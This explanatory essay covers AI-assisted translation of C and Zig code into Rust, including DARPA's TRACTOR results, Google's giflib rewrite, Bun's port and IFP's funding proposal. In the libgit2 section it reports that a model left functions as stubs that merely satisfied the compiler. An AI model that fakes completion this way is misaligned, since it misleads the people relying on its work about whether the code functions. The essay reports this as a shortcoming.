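Translating C into Rust line by line is easy, and software could do it before language models existed. The result has the same flaws as the original. Here is a mechanical translation of a C function that receives a pointer to a list, followed by a safe version:

```rust
// Mechanical translation: can still read outside the list
pub unsafe fn get_mark(marks: *const i32, i: i32) -> i32 {
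    *marks.offset(i as isize)
}

// Safe rewrite: a bad position gives None
pub fn get_mark(marks: &[i32], i: usize) -> Option<i32> {
    marks.get(i).copied()
}
```

A C pointer doesn't record how long the list is or which part of the program should free it, so the mechanical translator produces a raw pointer and marks the function unsafe. To write the second version, a translator has to work out what the pointer means from the rest of the program and then change every place that calls the function, and AI can do much of this work.

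### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

TRACTOR, a research programme run by the US military agency DARPA, aims to translate C automatically into Rust of the quality a skilled developer would write. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes the tool Intel built for the programme.

Ordinary software controls most of the process. It works out which parts of the C program depend on which others and starts with those that don't depend on any others. It gives a language model one function or data structure at a time, along with the Rust written so far and examples of how the C program uses that item. A setting in each file makes the compiler reject any unsafe code. If the result compiles, the tool connects it to the remaining C through a thin layer and runs the program's tests on the combined code. If a test fails, the model tries again. The connecting layer needs unsafe code, but the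 tool can remove it once no C is left.

The programme's evaluators supplied 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, chosen for features that make memory safety difficult. Intel counted a project as translated only if the Rust version passed all its tests.

| Model | Projects translated without feedback from tests | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

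Many old libraries lack good tests, so Arvinte and Cornelius also had Mythos Preview write some. For 68 of the libraries, its tests covered an average of 88 per cent of the code's branches, at a median cost of $4.20. These tests guided the translations as well as expert-written tests did, though the libraries had at most 3,500 lines.

A larger experiment shows what happens without tests. The tool translated about 112,000 lines of C from libgit2, a library for tracking versions of files, into about 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe code. There were about 4,600 functions and other items, at 55 cents each:

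4,600 × $0.55 ≈ $2,500

The translation compiled, but several commands crashed immediately when run. In one place the Rust code compared the addresses of two items instead of their contents, so it never found a match. The model had also left some file functions unimplemented, with just enough code for the compiler to accept them. Repairs took a person eight hours and another $6.50 of AI use. After that, a benchmark script ran without crashing, and one command gave exactly the right output on a large collection of files. The repairs took little time and money, but these results fall well short of showing that the whole library works.

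### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google's security team used AI on giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images. Giflib is a natural first choice because an image library reads untrusted files and its attack surface is easy to see.

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents AI translation into Rust as a way to replace the C and C++ libraries that other programs depend on. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how the team automated the translation from C and kept the result compatible with the old library, so that other programs could go on using it. The team then compared the two versions by differential fuzzing, which gives both the same input and reports any difference in what they do. The Rust version ran as fast as the C, but Google found that AI translation still needs human oversight.

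Runtime Verification, a formal-methods company, describes a similar comparison in more detail. Its engineers rewrote a parser from the Linux kernel that had contained an out-of-bounds write, CVE-2024-53104. They first copied the C code out of the kernel byte for byte so that it could run alone. The original code counted the items in one pass to decide how much memory to reserve, then wrote them in a second. The flaw occurred when the second pass wrote more items than the first had counted, so the engineers kept both passes. Giving the C version an oversized buffer would have made testing easier but hidden the flaw. They then wrote a safe Rust version that returns results in the same form, noted every place where it departs from the C, and fuzzed the two together.

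Someone still has to judge whether each difference is a bug in the translation. If a malformed GIF makes the C version write outside its buffer and the Rust version return an error, the Rust version is correct. If the Rust version decodes a valid GIF with one wrong colour, the translation is wrong. When both versions accept a file they should reject, the fuzzer reports nothing, because it only checks the Rust version against the C version.

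### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

The largest of these examples is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved it from Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and his team kept finding use-after-free errors and memory leaks despite constant fuzzing and testing with a sanitizer. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the port by hand, and says they would never have started. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released.

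Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. Two other agents, told to assume the translation was wrong, reviewed each new file without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Further rounds fixed compiler errors and then failing tests. The tests, which contain more than a million checks, are written in TypeScript, so they worked for both versions. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line.

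About 4 per cent of the new code is inside unsafe blocks, the same share as in Android's Rust. The code uses the `unsafe` keyword roughly 13,000 times, and 78 per cent of the blocks are a single line, such as a call to a C library. Sumner expects the number to fall as the team tidies up the code. But Bun also includes several C and C++ libraries, among them the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser, and the port did not change them.

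The new code also had memory errors. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) relayed a report that a function marked safe could return a reference to memory the program had already released. The proposed fix was to mark the function unsafe. *2026 W20* (2026), a weekly change log, records that the team began running Miri, a tool that detects forbidden memory use in Rust, and fixed a serious error of a related kind. A faithful port can easily contain such soundness bugs, because Zig doesn't require programmers to state how long each pointer is valid.

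By July the team had also found and fixed 19 cases where something that used to work had broken:

535,496 ÷ 19 ≈ one per 28,000 lines

Most of the bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` check always evaluates the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` skips that expression in the released version. One such expression also added a file to a list, so the feature worked in testing and failed for users. In another case, the agents had copied an old off-by-one error from the Zig version, and Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of a list.

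Against those 19, the new version fixes 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the old one, and it runs 2 to 5 per cent faster in Sumner's tests. That looks like a good trade for a program with Bun's tests.

### The Great Refactor

IFP wants to do this for open-source software on a national scale. In August 2025 it proposed a non-profit organisation with about $100 million over five years to translate 100 million lines of widely used code into Rust before 2030. The US government would provide $50 to $75 million of that, and technology companies 30 to 40 per cent. The organisation would choose libraries that many programs depend on and that have few maintainers but enough tests to check a translation. Parsers and network code would come first. Security and Rust experts would review the translations, and staff would help maintainers and Linux distributors adopt them.

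The budget is $1 per line. At Bun's price per line, the AI use for 100 million lines would cost about $31 million, and at libgit2's about $2 million. Most of the money could therefore go to checking and adoption, where IFP expects the main difficulties. IFP plans to spend about 70 per cent of the budget on expert staff.

IFP expects to save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities at a cost of $4.8 million each, and that every vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. From those figures, it is possible to work out how many memory errors the translation would have to remove:

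0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000 saved per error

$2 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 74,000 errors

That is more than all the vulnerabilities published in 2025, and it works out to about 740 per million lines, close to Google's highest density for C and C++. That density seems far too high for old libraries that people have been fixing for years. At a tenth of it, the savings would be about $200 million. The project would still pay for itself, but with a much smaller margin, and only if people used the new libraries.

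The same prices allow a rough test of premise 5. At 31 cents a line, AI could translate all 173.6 million unsafe lines in CISA's 2024 study for about $54 million. At Bun's speed, one team would need nearly ten years and ten teams would need about one year. Translation itself is no longer the obstacle, but much of that code is in operating systems and browsers, which are harder to test than Bun and depend more on unsafe operations.

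### What a rewrite can break

A translation can replace a memory error with a logic bug. The address comparison in libgit2 made a command crash, which people notice. If the same mistake occurred in code that checks whether a security certificate has been withdrawn, the program would never find a match and would accept every withdrawn certificate. Matsakis, one of Rust's designers, warns that passing a few tests means little when an agent has misunderstood the task, and that Rust's checks can't show that a program does the right thing. For code that handles logins or permissions, the risk could easily outweigh the benefit.

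Maintainers may also be unable to look after the rewritten code. Vumetric's *CISA Report Finds Most Open-Source Projects Contain Memory-Unsafe Code* (2024) quotes the agencies' concern that maintainers may lack both the time for a rewrite and expertise in the new language. AI has reduced the time needed but may have made the lack of expertise worse, since a volunteer who knows every line of a C library could end up with 100,000 lines of unfamiliar Rust. Sumner kept the structure of the old code so that his team would recognise it, but Bun has a paid team. If a library's only maintainer leaves after the rewrite, there may be nobody to fix the next logic bug.

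If the maintainer declines the new version, there will be two libraries to fix separately, and a logic bug from the original will probably be in both. The Rust version protects only users whose programs adopt it. If those are 30 per cent of the library's users, the other 70 per cent remain as exposed as before, and possibly more so if volunteers divide their time between the two versions. Keeping the old interface makes switching easier, which is a good reason to copy Google's approach with giflib. IFP proposes measuring adoption as well as lines translated.

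### Which option suits which code

| Code | Most suitable option | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New components | Write in a memory-safe language | Adds hardly any memory errors to the stock |
| Small parsers and decoders with good tests | AI translation with differential fuzzing | Exposed to strangers, and easy to compare with the original |
| Stable C libraries that nobody wants to rewrite | Proof of the compiled code | Users and maintainers keep the same code |
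| Operating systems and browsers | Patch with AI now, and translate the exposed parts first | Too large and too dependent on hardware for one rewrite |
| Login and permission code | Patch, and prove the main rules | A new logic bug could do more harm than an old memory error |
| Firmware that works directly with hardware | Patch, and add memory tagging or CHERI in new devices | Safe Rust can't express some of the operations |
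| Devices that no longer get updates | Isolate or replace | No change to the source code will reach them |

Premise 5 is strongest for the second row. A parser of a few thousand lines might take days to translate, and spyware companies attack this kind of code. Operating systems and browsers will take many years to migrate completely, so most of their old code will still be in C or C++ when AI attackers target it. Patching has to protect that code until it is migrated, and the companies behind those programs have the staff to do it. The outlook is worst for volunteer projects with thousands of unanswered reports, where spending $100 million on reviewers and maintainers might achieve more than spending it on models.
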